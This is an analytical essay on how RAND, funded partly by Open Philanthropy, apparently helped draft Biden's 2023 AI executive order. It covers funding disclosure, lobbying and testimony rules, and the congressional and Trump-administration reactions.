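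Allen wanted DNA companies to be able to recognise dangerous sequences that nobody had made before, since AI might help people design pathogens not on any official list. He also wanted deepfake software to leave hidden marks that a computer could detect. Murdick doubted that chatbots added much to the danger of biological weapons, because the information was already easy to get, and thought DNA screening was probably a higher priority. For AI in general, he wanted voluntary and mandatory reports of harm that had already happened. In their spoken testimony, neither man proposed making companies report large clusters or training runs.

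The June hearing was similar. Shahin Farshchi, a venture capitalist, wanted the government to give start-ups and researchers better access to computing. Clement Delangue, who ran the AI company Hugging Face, argued for open models. Rumman Chowdhury of Harvard wanted money and legal protection for outside experts who test AI systems. She was helping to organise a large public red-teaming exercise with White House support, so officials did not need RAND to introduce them to red-team testing.

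These hearings are a small sample, but they suggest that compute-based reporting was not yet standard advice in Washington. Open Philanthropy also funded CSET, but CSET's director made a different case from RAND's.

Senators had also heard the idea elsewhere. Before any of the September witnesses spoke, Mitt Romney said that some people had suggested tracking powerful chips to see who made them and where they went. He did not know whether this was realistic.

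### What the government could already do

Other parts of Section 4 extended policies that were already in place. On 19 January 2021, his last full day in office, President Trump signed Executive Order 13984, which directed the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers. Biden's order used the same definitions of cloud services and extended the requirements to foreign resellers and large AI training runs. Matheny and Alstott also wanted cloud companies to check their customers, but Trump had ordered a version of this more than two years earlier.

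Matheny had long been interested in DNA screening, but the order directed the White House science office to build on "existing United States Government guidance", so RAND did not introduce officials to the subject.

The Commerce Department had long used the Defense Production Act for industry surveys, so it did not need RAND to point out the law. When Romney asked at the September hearing who should be responsible for AI safety, Alstott named the department's Bureau of Industry and Security as one possibility, along with Homeland Security, the Energy Department and a new independent agency.

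### Which provisions point to RAND?

The table lists the earliest versions found in these documents. Someone may have proposed any of them earlier in private or in a less prominent publication.

| Part of the order | Earlier versions | Does it point to RAND? |
|---|---|---|
| Using the Defense Production Act to require reports on clusters, training and models | Matheny, 19 April 2023 | Yes, more clearly than anything else |
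| Training threshold of 10^26 operations | Matheny, 22 June 2023; Anderljung and colleagues, July 2023; Alstott, 19 September 2023 | To some extent |
| Reports on how developers protect model weights | Muehlhauser, 17 April 2023, and Matheny, 19 April 2023, both as security requirements; company commitments, July 2023 | Only weakly |
| Reports on foreign cloud customers | Executive Order 13984, January 2021, for identity checks | Only weakly |
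| DNA screening | Existing government guidance; Alstott, 19 September 2023 | Only weakly |
| The four subjects for red-team tests | Company commitments, July 2023 | No |
| Examples of dangerous abilities | Anderljung and colleagues, July 2023 | No |
| Cluster threshold of 10^20 operations per second; biological threshold of 10^23 operations | None | Unknown |

Even a close match cannot show who persuaded whom. RAND may have thought of the reporting requirements and convinced officials to adopt them, as the anonymous researcher alleged. Or officials may have decided what they wanted and asked RAND to put it into precise language, in which case RAND's staff would likely have used the definitions and numbers they already had.

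Both may also have taken the idea from somewhere else. For instance, the order and the July paper both describe foundation models as trained on "broad data", generally with self-supervision. Neither had to copy the other, because the phrase comes from an earlier academic report that the July paper cites. The common source for the reporting duty could be the White House. Matheny, Alstott and Buchanan had all worked there, and they may have discussed ways to monitor computing power long before any of them wrote about it for Congress or the president.

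Alstott's testimony is especially hard to interpret because it came so late. By 19 September, RAND may already have been sending text to the White House, so he could have been telling Congress what he was also telling officials, or repeating ideas he had heard from them.

Matheny's April testimony is better evidence. He gave it three months before the company commitments, and it combined several features that later appeared together in Section 4.2: compulsory reports, the Defense Production Act, and coverage of clusters, training runs and models. None of the other 2023 proposals described here has that combination. Matheny had proposed this approach in public, and his staff then helped write an order that used it. RAND therefore probably contributed to this part of the order. However, an official who wanted compulsory reports without a new law might have found Section 705 anyway, and officials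 may have chosen the approach before they asked for help.

Matheny had wanted to go further than reporting requirements. Anderljung and colleagues quote him as saying, "I think we need a licensing regime", with limits on sharing the most capable models and security guarantees before their release. Muehlhauser also favoured licences, but the order did not require them. If RAND wrote the first draft of Section 4.2, either RAND left out its chief executive's most ambitious proposal or officials removed it.

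## Was the funding disclosed?

Open Philanthropy listed its gifts to RAND, with the amounts, on its website. But RAND thanked unnamed "RAND supporters" in its reports on AI, and Alstott named no donors in his written testimony to the Senate. Neither organisation announced that RAND was helping the White House with the executive order, and probably no law required them to.

### What Open Philanthropy published

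Open Philanthropy's web page for the April 2023 gift lists the amount, Matheny's authority to decide how to spend it, the programmes he chose, and the officer who recommended the gift. The page for the October gift has the same details. Good Ventures posted matching entries on its own website, so anyone who looked up either funder could find the gifts to RAND.

The foundation was less open about timing. Neither page shows when it went online. The page for the October gift is first known to have been online on 21 June 2024, almost eight months after the award. Senator Cruz's staff visited both pages that day, according to the footnotes in the letter that the Senate Commerce Committee published.

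The April gift was probably online by December 2023, when Politico reported that the foundation had given RAND more than $15 million that year. DailyAI, summarising the story, said the money was for AI and biosecurity, which suggests Politico was counting the April gift and a biosecurity payment, not the two AI gifts. If Politico took its figure from the foundation's website, the October gift was probably still missing from the site six weeks after Biden signed the order.

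As a private foundation, Good Ventures also had to list its grants in a public tax return. But its return for the year to June 2023 was not due until mid-November, after the order came out.

Open Philanthropy published much more about its 2014 grant to RAND for the $103,000 Vermont marijuana study. It listed RAND's grant proposal among its sources, along with notes from its conversation with Mark Kleiman, the drug policy researcher who later told it about the project. It also let RAND staff see a draft of the page. The April 2023 page has a few sentences and no documents. Readers can learn from it that the money was discretionary, but they cannot check what Matheny and the foundation agreed.

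### RAND's list of funders

RAND's AI centre now links to what it calls the full list of funders. The link leads to a page for all of RAND, which has more than 380 clients, grantmakers and donors. The page does not show which of them paid for the centre's work. It also covers only the financial year that ended in September 2025, so it does not show who supported RAND in 2023.

The names "Open Philanthropy", "Good Ventures" and "Moskovitz" do not appear on the page. RAND lists the foundation only under its new name, as the adviser behind a gift from the National Philanthropic Trust. The foundation adopted that name in November 2025, about two years after the order, so RAND must have written the entry after that. RAND last updated the page in October 2026.

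RAND did not have to name the adviser, though. In a second entry it listed only the trust, and for gifts from Fidelity Charitable and Vanguard Charitable, which also manage accounts for donors, it listed only those charities. On this page, at least, RAND was more open about Coefficient Giving than about other donors who gave in the same way.

A donor can also support people at RAND without giving RAND any money. Cruz pointed to the Horizon Institute for Public Service, an Open Philanthropy-funded group that places AI specialists in federal agencies and Washington think tanks, including RAND. Matheny sat on Horizon's board. If Horizon paid a fellow who worked at RAND, a list of RAND's own donors would not show the payment. Cruz asked RAND to identify everyone whose work there had been paid for by another organisation since January 2021.

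### Funding notes in reports and testimony

RAND promises in its integrity policy "disclosure of the source of funding of published research". For its AI work, RAND has mostly disclosed the type of funding but not the funders' names.

| Document | How it describes its funding | Does it name Open Philanthropy as a funder? |
|---|---|---|
| Web page for Matheny's Senate testimony, March 2023 | No funding note | No; the first of the 2023 gifts came a month later |
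| Alstott's Senate testimony, September 2023 | No funding note | No |
| Final report on AI and biological attacks, 2024 | "gifts from RAND supporters and income from operations" | No |
| Final report on securing model weights, 2024 | "gifts from RAND supporters" | No |
| Report on securing AI research insights, 2026 | "income from operations and gifts and grants from philanthropic supporters" | No, but it refers readers to a donor list |

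Alstott told senators about his previous jobs in the White House and at IARPA, and about the four research centres RAND runs for the government. He did not mention that RAND was also receiving private money for work on AI policy. A footnote repeats RAND's promise to disclose who funds its published research, but adds that testimony "is not a research publication". RAND could therefore technically keep its promise while its staff recommended laws to Congress without naming a donor.

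This is a serious gap in the policy. Readers of a research report can at least examine its methods and evidence, but senators had to rely more on Alstott's judgement because his testimony made six recommendations in only a few pages. It would have taken one sentence to tell them that Open Philanthropy supported RAND's work in this field.

For its 2024 report on biological weapons, RAND asked teams of researchers to plan a biological attack. Eight teams used an AI chatbot as well as the internet, and four used only the internet. Experts scored the plans on a nine-point scale. The teams with chatbots scored 0.22 points lower on average, a difference small enough to be due to chance. RAND concluded that the models available in summer 2023 gave an attacker no meaningful help, but warned that later models might.

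Open Philanthropy was probably among the unnamed supporters. It was giving RAND money for both AI and biosecurity in August and September 2023, when the teams were at work. Alstott oversaw the group of projects that included the study, and the study thanks Matheny for emphasising the importance of RAND's research on AI and biological risks.

If so, the foundation helped pay for a study whose result was awkward for people worried about AI. It was also awkward for Alstott, who had told the Senate while the exercise was still running that existing models were "already capable of assisting nonstate actors" with attacks that would cause pandemics. The study is small, and the researchers estimated that confirming a difference of 0.22 points would take a sample ten times as large. But it supports RAND's claim that donors do not decide its findings, and naming Open Philanthropy would have made that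 evidence easier to see.

In the acknowledgments of its report on model weights, RAND (2024) thanks Holden Karnofsky, among others, for help with "editing, reviewing, and strategic thinking", but does not mention that he co-founded Open Philanthropy. The omission may be innocent, since the list gives no affiliation for anyone else either, and the project had separate peer reviewers from RAND and another think tank. RAND also does not say what Karnofsky contributed or whether he still worked for the foundation at the time.

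Karnofsky, a co-founder of the foundation, helped with a report that RAND paid for with gifts, which is closer involvement than giving money. The foundation's public descriptions of its own gifts mention no right to see drafts. Alstott co-wrote the report, and Matheny co-wrote the 2023 interim version. Only a reader who already knew who Karnofsky was would have noticed the connection. RAND added acknowledgments in a June 2024 revision, so Karnofsky's name may not have been in the original May version.

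RAND has since expanded its standard note. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) says that the centre started the research itself and paid for it partly with philanthropic gifts and grants. The paper refers readers to "a complete list of donors and funders" and says that donors have no influence over findings or recommendations.

This is an improvement, but they refer to RAND's general list of funders, which leaves out anyone who gave less than $100,000. The assurance also covers only findings and recommendations, not the choice of research topics.

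### Did the White House know?

There is no public record that RAND told the officials it helped who was paying for its AI work. RAND's promise about published research would not have applied to a draft paragraph emailed to an official. If RAND did the work under a federal contract, the conflict-of-interest rules in that contract might have required more disclosure.

Some officials probably knew about the foundation anyway. Ben Buchanan, the president's adviser on AI, had worked under Matheny at CSET when Open Philanthropy was providing almost all of CSET's money. He would very likely not have been surprised that the foundation was supporting Matheny again. He is less likely to have known the size of the gifts, or whether they paid the salaries of the people sending him text. Officials and lawyers who reviewed the order later may not have known that RAND was involved.

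Officials also contributed to RAND's donor-funded research. For the model-weights report, RAND interviewed 32 experts, including six government specialists in information security. It thanked Anne Neuberger, then Biden's deputy national security adviser for cyber, for her insights. RAND could easily have explained its funding to these officials, but it is unknown whether it did.

White House records may eventually show whether the funding was disclosed. Under the Presidential Records Act, the public can start requesting Biden's records in January 2030, five years after he left office, though some confidential advice can stay closed for longer. Any drafts that RAND sent to the White House science office may be available sooner, because that office has to answer freedom of information requests even while a president is in power.

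### What the law requires

No general federal law requires a think tank to publish its donors' names, even if the think tank helps to write an executive order. RAND must file an annual tax return, but as a public charity it can remove donors' names from the public copy. A private foundation such as Good Ventures must name the organisations it pays. This difference partly explains why the donor's records are more informative than RAND's.

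Lobbying law comes closest to requiring disclosure. The Lobbying Disclosure Act covers attempts to influence executive orders, and everyone who works in the Executive Office of the President counts as an official whom an organisation can lobby. In 2023, an organisation like RAND had to register if it met both of these tests:

- an employee made more than one lobbying contact and spent at least 20% of their working time on lobbying over three months; and
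- the organisation spent more than $14,000 on lobbying in a quarter.

Twenty percent of three months is about two and a half weeks of full-time work, and $14,000 would pay for about three weeks at RAND's average cost per employee. Time spent preparing for a contact also counts, so a researcher who spent much of the summer drafting parts of the order could have exceeded both thresholds.

However, the exemption for information that officials specifically request might have covered at least part of RAND's work. Outsiders can't tell whether RAND should have registered without seeing the drafts and the requests.

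If RAND had registered to lobby, the public would have learned about its work but not necessarily about its donor. A quarterly lobbying report lists the issues an organisation lobbied on and the government bodies it contacted. It has to name an outside funder only if that funder gave more than $5,000 for the lobbying in a quarter and actively took part in planning, supervising or controlling it. A foundation that gives a chief executive money to spend as he likes would not normally meet the second condition.

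Reports on lobbying between July and September 2023 were due on 20 October. If RAND had registered and listed the executive order, the public could have known about its work on the order ten days before Biden signed it.

### Disclosure by witnesses

The House of Representatives asks witnesses from outside government to disclose federal grants and contracts, and payments from foreign governments, that relate to the subject of the hearing. This covers money received in the past three years by the witness or the organisation they represent. Witnesses must also declare whether they are a director, officer or adviser of an organisation with an interest in the subject.

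The House disclosure form does not require a witness to name an American foundation, so Matheny could have completed it fully without mentioning Open Philanthropy when he testified to the House Science Committee in June 2023. The question about outside positions might have covered his seat on the trust that helps choose Anthropic's board, if he already held it. Anthropic published an account of the trust that September, on the same day that Alstott testified.

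The Senate has no equivalent chamber-wide rule, although its committees can set their own. RAND gave three of its four testimonies on AI that year to Senate committees. Both chambers' rules reflect an older worry that witnesses might be speaking for a government that pays them. They are poorly suited to cases where the money comes from a domestic donor with strong views on the hearing's subject.

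### What voluntary standards ask

Voluntary standards are stricter. Transparify, a group that began rating think tanks' financial openness in 2014, gave its top mark to those that disclosed all their donors, how much each gave and which projects the money supported. Think tanks that named donors but published little or no financial information got much lower marks.

RAND's current page would not earn the top mark, because it gives no amount for any individual donor and does not match donors to projects. Open Philanthropy's pages list the amounts of its own gifts, but even with both sources, a reader cannot tell which RAND reports the foundation paid for.

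Even if Matheny put money from several donors into one research fund, so that no report could be matched to a single donor, RAND could have named all the fund's main donors in each report that used it. That would have been easy, and closer to the ordinary meaning of disclosing "the source of funding". RAND can reasonably argue that a general gift is hard to divide among projects, but naming the donors wouldn't have required dividing it.

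### Unease inside RAND

Some RAND employees worried about the donor before RAND's work on the order became public. In Politico's recording of an internal meeting, staff raised concerns about RAND's work on AI. This was apparently the meeting where Matheny told employees, a few days before Biden signed the order, that RAND had helped with it.

In *The billionaire bucks shaping AI policy*, a Politico newsletter, Schreckinger (2023) reported that some RAND employees feared it had become a way of putting effective altruism's ideas into policy after taking Open Philanthropy's money. He called this a "wave" of concern but did not report how many people shared it. RAND has around 2,000 staff, so a few sharp questions at a meeting could come from a small minority.

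RAND said that Open Philanthropy's funding did not influence the substance of its policy recommendations, which addresses the charge that a donor dictated what RAND told the government. Brendan Bordelon, the reporter who broke the story, made a different argument when Schreckinger interviewed him. He accepted that think tanks are often close to government and that officials often move to them, but he was concerned about the combination of money and an ideological movement.

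As Bordelon understood it, the foundation often sets few conditions beyond the area it wants a grantee to work on. He thought this was enough to change the debate, since many think tanks would take the money and conclude that catastrophic AI risk was the most important subject. He could be right about RAND's choice of subjects even if RAND is telling the truth about its recommendations.

Bordelon also described a "chilling effect", saying that policy experts who thought the evidence for catastrophic risk was weak were reluctant to criticise a generous funder publicly. This would help explain why the harshest account of RAND's role came from a researcher Politico did not name, but it does not make that account more accurate. Employees may also want anonymity for other reasons, including fear for their jobs.

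### What could a reader have known in October 2023?

A careful reader could have learned a lot about the people and ideas involved. Matheny and Alstott had publicly asked Congress to make companies report large computing clusters, and Matheny had also proposed reports on training runs. In a published interview in the summer of 2023, Matheny said that RAND had a lot of unconstrained money, some of it from foundations. The press was also starting to cover the wider network. Ten days before the order, Matsakis (2023) reported in *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* that Moskovitz and others were funding groups that wanted to influence how lawmakers regulated AI. Her article was about groups formed in recent months, whereas RAND was 75 years old.

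The reader might also have found the April gift of $5.5 million, if Open Philanthropy had posted it by then. That was about a third of the $16 million the foundation gave RAND for AI and emerging technology in 2023. Open Philanthropy had almost certainly not yet posted the October gift, and RAND's accounts for the year to September could not have been ready.

RAND's work on the order was the part that public research could not have uncovered. A reader who compared the order with Matheny's testimony might have noticed the resemblance and suspected that RAND had advised the White House, but would have needed someone involved to confirm it. Matheny told RAND's employees in late October, and Politico made it public seven weeks later.

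## How did Congress and later the Trump administration respond?

On 14 December 2023, just before Politico first reported RAND's help with the executive order, six members of the House Science Committee, three from each party, wrote to NIST, the government's standards agency. They had learned that NIST planned to pay outside groups, reportedly including RAND, for research on AI safety. They complained mostly about scientific standards. Senator Cruz and the Trump administration later attacked the politics and ideology of people working on AI risk.

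### The planned NIST grants

The order gave NIST much of the work of writing guidance on AI safety. The agency was short of money, and its new AI Safety Institute was likely to need outside researchers.

NIST staff told the committee's staff about the grants on 2 November, three days after Biden signed the order. In *Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank* (2023), Heather Vaughan, a spokesperson for the committee's Republican chair, Frank Lucas, described the meeting to Politico and said NIST intended to fund two outside groups without any apparent competition or public notice. Nobody mentioned the plan at NIST's public listening session on the institute on 17 November, or at a briefing for congressional staff on 11 December. The lawmakers sent their letter three days later.

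Lucas signed it with Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, and the Republican and Democratic leaders of two subcommittees. They wrote that findings in AI safety were often "self-referential" and had not improved through expert criticism, and that researchers disagreed about the field's scope and definitions, according to the Office of Rep. Valerie Foushee's *Science Committee Leaders Stress Importance of Diligence in NIST AI Safety Research* (2023). They also accused outside groups of hiding behind secrecy and failing to support their claims. They warned that developing good tests for successive generations of language models could take years, and said NIST should not rush. They asked for a briefing on how the institute would choose its grantees and use its money. Nextgov's *House lawmakers press for transparency in NIST's new AI grant funding* reported that the lawmakers wanted to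 avoid paying for invalid tests or for research that companies would keep secret.

In a footnote, the lawmakers cited a recent RAND report on AI and biosecurity as a worrying example of research published without academic peer review. They probably meant an early report on RAND's exercise in planning biological attacks with chatbots, since RAND did not publish the final version until 2024. The criticism was fair, but it applies to most think-tank reports, which reach officials faster than journal articles partly because they skip peer review.

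The lawmakers did not name RAND as an intended grantee. Politico got RAND's name from two anonymous people who it said knew about the plan. One was an AI researcher and the other was an AI policy professional at a large technology company. Vaughan would neither confirm nor deny that RAND was one of the two groups. Lofgren's spokesperson declined to comment, and RAND did not answer questions about a partnership.

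The same two people told Politico that committee members and staff were worried about RAND's link to Open Philanthropy and its growing interest in existential risk. No lawmaker said so on the record. The policy professional was surprised that RAND could take the foundation's money and still get government money for this work. That objection is weak by itself, because RAND has combined foundation money with government contracts since 1948. The policy professional's better objection was that researchers on existential risk had no benchmarks. NIST specialises in measurement, and an agency planning to pay for tests of dangerous AI would need to know what counted as a good test, whoever else was funding the researchers.

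NIST told Politico that it was exploring a competitive process and that "no determinations have been made". This is hard to reconcile with what Vaughan said the committee's staff had heard six weeks earlier. NIST may have changed its plans after the complaints, or its staff may have presented a tentative idea as a decision. The agency would not say whether it had mentioned RAND on 2 November. It is unclear whether NIST ever paid RAND for this research, because the published accounts cover only the plan.

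The lawmakers did not oppose the institute itself. In February 2024, Lofgren and two other signers of the letter, Haley Stevens and Jay Obernolte, asked for an extra $10 million to set it up, according to the Office of Rep. Haley Stevens' *Stevens and Obernolte Request Additional $10 Million to Secure U.S. AI Leadership* (2024). They wanted the government to do more work on AI safety, with better science and open competition for grants.

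### Senator Cruz's letter to Matheny

Senator Ted Cruz opposed the order and began by scrutinizing the people carrying it out. In July 2024 he asked the Commerce Department, the National Science Foundation and other agencies about staff whose salaries came from outside government, as reported in Axios' *Ted Cruz probes tech money funding Biden AI staff* (2024). He was especially interested in the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, the law Matheny had used to bring Ben Buchanan into the White House. Cruz complained in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Opens Investigation into Big Tech Funding Salaries of Biden Admin* (2024) that agencies did not have to report such assignments to the federal personnel office. He gave the agencies until 15 July to answer.

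Cruz wrote to Matheny on 13 September, less than eight weeks before the presidential election. In the letter, which the Senate Commerce Committee (2024) published, he accused RAND of having an outsized role in drafting the order and of earlier helping the Biden administration censor Americans online. He linked the two accusations by claiming that officials had missed their chance to control social media in its infancy and did not want to make the same mistake with AI.

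#### His claims about the order

Cruz relied almost entirely on Politico's December 2023 article for his account of RAND's part in the drafting. His footnotes cite it for Matheny's remarks to staff, RAND's reply and the "substantial" drafts. The letter therefore repeats Politico's findings without independently confirming them.

Cruz added the comparison with Alstott's six recommendations, and it overstated the match. He also listed RAND's ties to Anthropic and OpenAI, and wrongly described Open Philanthropy as the charitable arm of these companies. The foundation gave away Moskovitz and Tuna's money, although Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic.

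Cruz also exaggerated what the order did, writing that it let officials monitor every company developing, or even considering, an AI model. But Section 4.2 covered only potential dual-use foundation models, and almost every model in use at the time was below its computing threshold. He said companies would have to report how well their systems met NIST's "woke" safety standards, though the interim tests were about dangers such as biological weapons and hacking.

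Cruz had a stronger case on secrecy. RAND had helped with a major presidential order and had not published what it contributed, who did the work or which officials it met. Cruz sat on the Senate committee responsible for science and technology, so he had good reason to ask about this.

#### His claims about censorship

Cruz opened the letter by quoting a description of a "far-reaching and widespread censorship campaign" on social media. The quotation comes from a dissent in *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), in which the Supreme Court ruled that the plaintiffs had no standing to sue. Cruz cited two government contracts and two publications as evidence about RAND.

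| Cruz's evidence | What it shows |
|---|---|
| A September 2021 contract | The Department of Homeland Security paid RAND to study which of its missions were vulnerable to false information |
| A June 2022 contract | The department paid RAND, without competition, to plan further research on countering false information |
| A May 2023 report on the "metaverse", or shared virtual worlds | RAND discussed tracking false information there and warned that it might be difficult |
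| An April 2024 paper on generative AI | RAND suggested ways for Congress to regulate AI content, including moderation rules and legal liability for developers |

This is evidence that RAND studied false information and that the government paid for some of the work. Cruz did not show that RAND had asked a social media company to remove a post, or that a company had removed one because of RAND's research. To link such contracts to censorship, he cited only watchdog groups' concerns about "awards like these". He also noted in a footnote that the Biden administration froze millions of dollars for this kind of research in the summer of 2022, so RAND may not have completed all of its work.

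The April 2024 paper is the best evidence for a narrower complaint about free speech. Its suggestions included requiring filters on what people put into AI systems and what the systems produce, which someone who cares about free speech could reasonably oppose. But RAND published the paper more than five months after Biden signed the order, so it is poor evidence of what RAND's staff contributed to the drafting.

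Cruz connected the two accusations mainly through Vice President Kamala Harris, who had called misinformation a threat to democracy in remarks at an AI summit just after Biden signed the order. He took her remarks as a guide to what the administration meant by AI harms. Section 4 of the order covered labelling AI-generated images, which has some bearing on speech. But the main reporting requirement is evidence against his reading, because officials left harm to society, the subject closest to his concern, out of its list of tests.

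#### What he asked for, and whether RAND answered

Cruz gave RAND two weeks, until 27 September, to meet five requests. He asked it to explain its role in the order, name the people who had worked on it, and list meetings with federal staff. He also asked for details of every federal grant or contract related to AI or false information since Biden took office.

The final request was far broader. The Benton Institute's *Sen Cruz Sounds Alarm Over Industry Role in AI Czar Harris' Censorship* (2024) summarises it as all the documents and research RAND had given the federal government since January 2021. RAND does hundreds of millions of dollars of federal work a year, including classified studies for the Pentagon, so two weeks would not have been nearly enough to comply.

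Neither RAND nor Cruz appears to have published an answer. RAND may have replied privately or not at all. Cruz could not force it to respond because Democrats controlled the Senate. He invited people with knowledge of RAND's work to contact his office, but no results have been made public.

In late 2024 Cruz turned to another organisation, asking the attorney general to investigate whether the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British nonprofit, should have registered as a foreign agent, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz Calls Out Potentially Illegal Foreign Influence on U.S. AI Policy* (2024). He became the committee's chairman in January 2025, when Republicans took control of the Senate. As chairman, he questioned the Future of Privacy Forum about using federal grants to promote state AI laws, according to the committee's *Sen. Cruz Investigates AI Nonprofit for Potential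 Misuse of Taxpayer Funds*.

Cruz also continued to allege government censorship. In October 2025 he released a report accusing the Biden administration of using its cybersecurity agency to press social media companies to police lawful speech, and held a hearing on the subject, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz* (2025). There is no public sign that he used his new powers to make RAND explain its part in the order.

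### The attack on Matheny in 2025

Fox News published its article on Matheny in September 2025, eight months after Trump revoked the order. The article presented him as a possible obstacle to Trump's AI policy. Its main source, the unnamed former Defense Department official, said that Matheny had been "very deliberate about inserting personnel" into government and its contractors since his 2017 talk.

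The official could point to a real speech, and Matheny's fellowship at RAND trains people for technology policy. But the article does not name anyone Matheny placed. Seven months later, the Washington Examiner documented one case when it obtained the records of Buchanan's move from CSET to the White House.

The evidence that RAND was still resisting Trump's policies was weaker. Fox cited two RAND social media posts. In one, RAND warned that AI would reshape the economics of cybersecurity, and in the other, that people were turning to chatbots as "pseudo-therapists" on a huge scale. Neither post concerned human extinction. The Trump administration itself became very worried about AI and cybersecurity the following spring.

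RAND's spokesperson replied that much of its research supported Trump's own AI Action Plan, including work on AI evaluations, secure data centres, energy for AI, cybersecurity and biosecurity. The spokesperson said Matheny understood that this administration might see AI policy differently from the last one, and that he wanted to help it advance American interests. RAND gets most of its income from the federal government, so it would probably say this to any president. The reply is still useful because anyone can look for the work it lists, and because RAND could offer both administrations the same expertise on evaluations and security.

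The Trump administration kept NIST's AI Safety Institute, the focus of the 2023 House letter, but renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Howard Lutnick, Trump's Commerce Secretary, said the centre would evaluate AI systems and keep them secure, and promised that standards would no longer limit innovators, according to The Daily Signal.

In May 2026, officials were preparing a voluntary testing plan. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI who had also supported the House lawmakers' call for better measurement, told Fortune (2026) that the administration had done a "180". When Trump signed the order in June, Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, called it a "rehash" of Biden's 2023 order and other proposals (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, *Warner Statement on Trump's AI Executive Order*, 2026). He was exaggerating, since the new order required no reports, but the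 administration had accepted the need to examine some models before their release.

### "Americanism, not effective altruism"

Three months later, the administration began attacking effective altruism by name. In mid-September 2026, several prominent people in AI called for slower development, citing the risk of catastrophe. According to *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026), Trump compared fears about AI to "Russiagate" and to his own impeachments. "The whole thing is a hoax," he told Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive.

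The Pentagon posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X. Emil Michael, its under secretary for research and engineering, told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from a "pretty dystopian" ideology. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, spoke of a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of linked organisations that wanted tougher regulation. *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) described the posts as part of an organised effort to cast effective altruists as the enemy.

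Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has also accused effective altruists of trying to bully the military with "sanctimonious rhetoric", according to *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026). Forlini explained the attacks as a way to discredit wider anxiety about AI before it led to legislation. The movement is an easy target for Republicans because most of its members lean left (about 70%, according to a 2024 survey). If the aim was to discredit anxiety about AI, it was not working, since public feeling against AI seemed to have grown after the campaign started. In a Politico poll, 63% of Americans said AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity.

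Effective altruism also had critics on the left. In *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism*, an opinion article in *The New Republic*, Gyauch-Lewis (2026) argued that it had given Silicon Valley's rich a moral excuse for the oligarchy they wanted to build.

In these published accounts, the officials did not talk about RAND or Matheny. Scribner mentioned Open Philanthropy, but for its $30 million donation to OpenAI in 2017, not its gifts to RAND. Yet RAND would have been an obvious target, given Matheny's 2017 talk, Open Philanthropy's gifts and RAND's help with Biden's order. The Pentagon was also one of RAND's biggest clients.

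### RAND's federal work since 2025

About ten weeks before posting its slogan, the Pentagon had awarded RAND a task order (an instruction to do work under an existing contract) worth up to $452.5 million. It went to the National Defense Research Institute, RAND's centre for the Office of the Secretary of Defense. Jamison (2026) reported in *RAND NDRI Lands $452M WHS Task Order for Defense Research & Analysis* that the work includes studies, computer models and war games to support the department's policy and planning.

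The Pentagon committed no funds when it made the award and would normally commit them as it requested work, so the headline figure is not money RAND has received. The contract could grow to about $985.6 million if the Pentagon takes up all its options.

The published completion date, 1 August 2026, is only a month after the award. The same date appears in ClearanceJobs' *Contracts Valued at $7.5 Million and Above*, which reprints the Pentagon's notice. The order is worth most of RAND's annual revenue, so RAND could hardly do all the work in a month. The notice may contain a mistake, or the date may apply only to an initial period.

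The previous contract, awarded in 2021, was worth up to $417 million over a maximum of five years. If the new order also covers five years, its maximum value is about $90 million a year, up from about $83 million. That increase of roughly 8.5% is less than inflation over the same period. The Pentagon was probably renewing a long relationship on similar terms, not rewarding RAND or expanding its role.

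The renewal is still significant, because Trump's officials could have used the review that preceded it to reduce RAND's work or look for a replacement. Instead, they approved an order whose maximum value is nearly ten times the $46 million that Open Philanthropy is known to have given RAND since Matheny took over. The order covers the whole range of defence policy, so it does not show that they approved of RAND's work on AI risk.

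The Air Force has also continued to use RAND for sensitive decisions. HigherGov's contract listing *FA701422D0001-FA701426F0029* describes an order to inform decisions about space-based interceptors, weapons in orbit that would shoot down missiles. Another HigherGov listing, *FA701422D0001-FA701426F0013*, describes an order for advice on replacing the Minuteman nuclear missile with the new Sentinel. The Air Force gave RAND both orders without competition.

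One Department of Homeland Security order for RAND's work survived the administration's cost-cutting drive. According to HigherGov's *70RSAT22D00000001-70RSAT25FR0000018*, officials checked the order against Trump's directive on government efficiency and classed it as a "non-covered contract". They later extended its possible end date from June to November 2027. The contract number shows that the order came under the same umbrella agreement as the June 2022 research on false information that Cruz had criticised, so the department was still using that agreement.

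RAND's finances appear to have suffered slightly in Trump's first year. Its total revenue grew by $45 million in the fiscal year to September 2025, but contributions grew by $64 million. Its other revenue, mostly from paid research, fell by about $19 million, or 4%. The accounts do not show whether federal cuts caused the fall, and there is no evidence linking it to the executive order or to Open Philanthropy.

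In the 2023 interview with Schneider, Matheny said the pressure on RAND was no worse than in earlier periods when politicians were unhappy with it. He thought this was partly because most of RAND's questions come from civil servants, who are not highly political and stay when administrations change. His explanation fits RAND's experience fairly well. He gave it months before the House letter and Politico's report, and more than three years before the Pentagon declared itself against effective altruism.

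## Did the money shape the policy?

Critics make three accusations about Open Philanthropy's money: that it bought access to the people writing the rules, that the rules favoured AI companies close to the foundation, and that worry about future catastrophes crowded out attention to the harms AI was already causing. These critics, who otherwise have little in common, include Senator Cruz, conservative writers, and academics who study racial bias in AI.

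### Did a donor buy access?

The bluntest version of this charge appeared in *Biden's AI Executive Order Embraces Radical Ideology Over Innovation*, a 2024 opinion article in The Federalist. Its author alleged "direct pay for play" because Moskovitz had met Biden after spending more than $50 million to help elect him. The author did not mention RAND or report what the two men discussed. A political donor on that scale can usually get a meeting whether or not he also funds think tanks, so the meeting is poor evidence about the RAND gifts.

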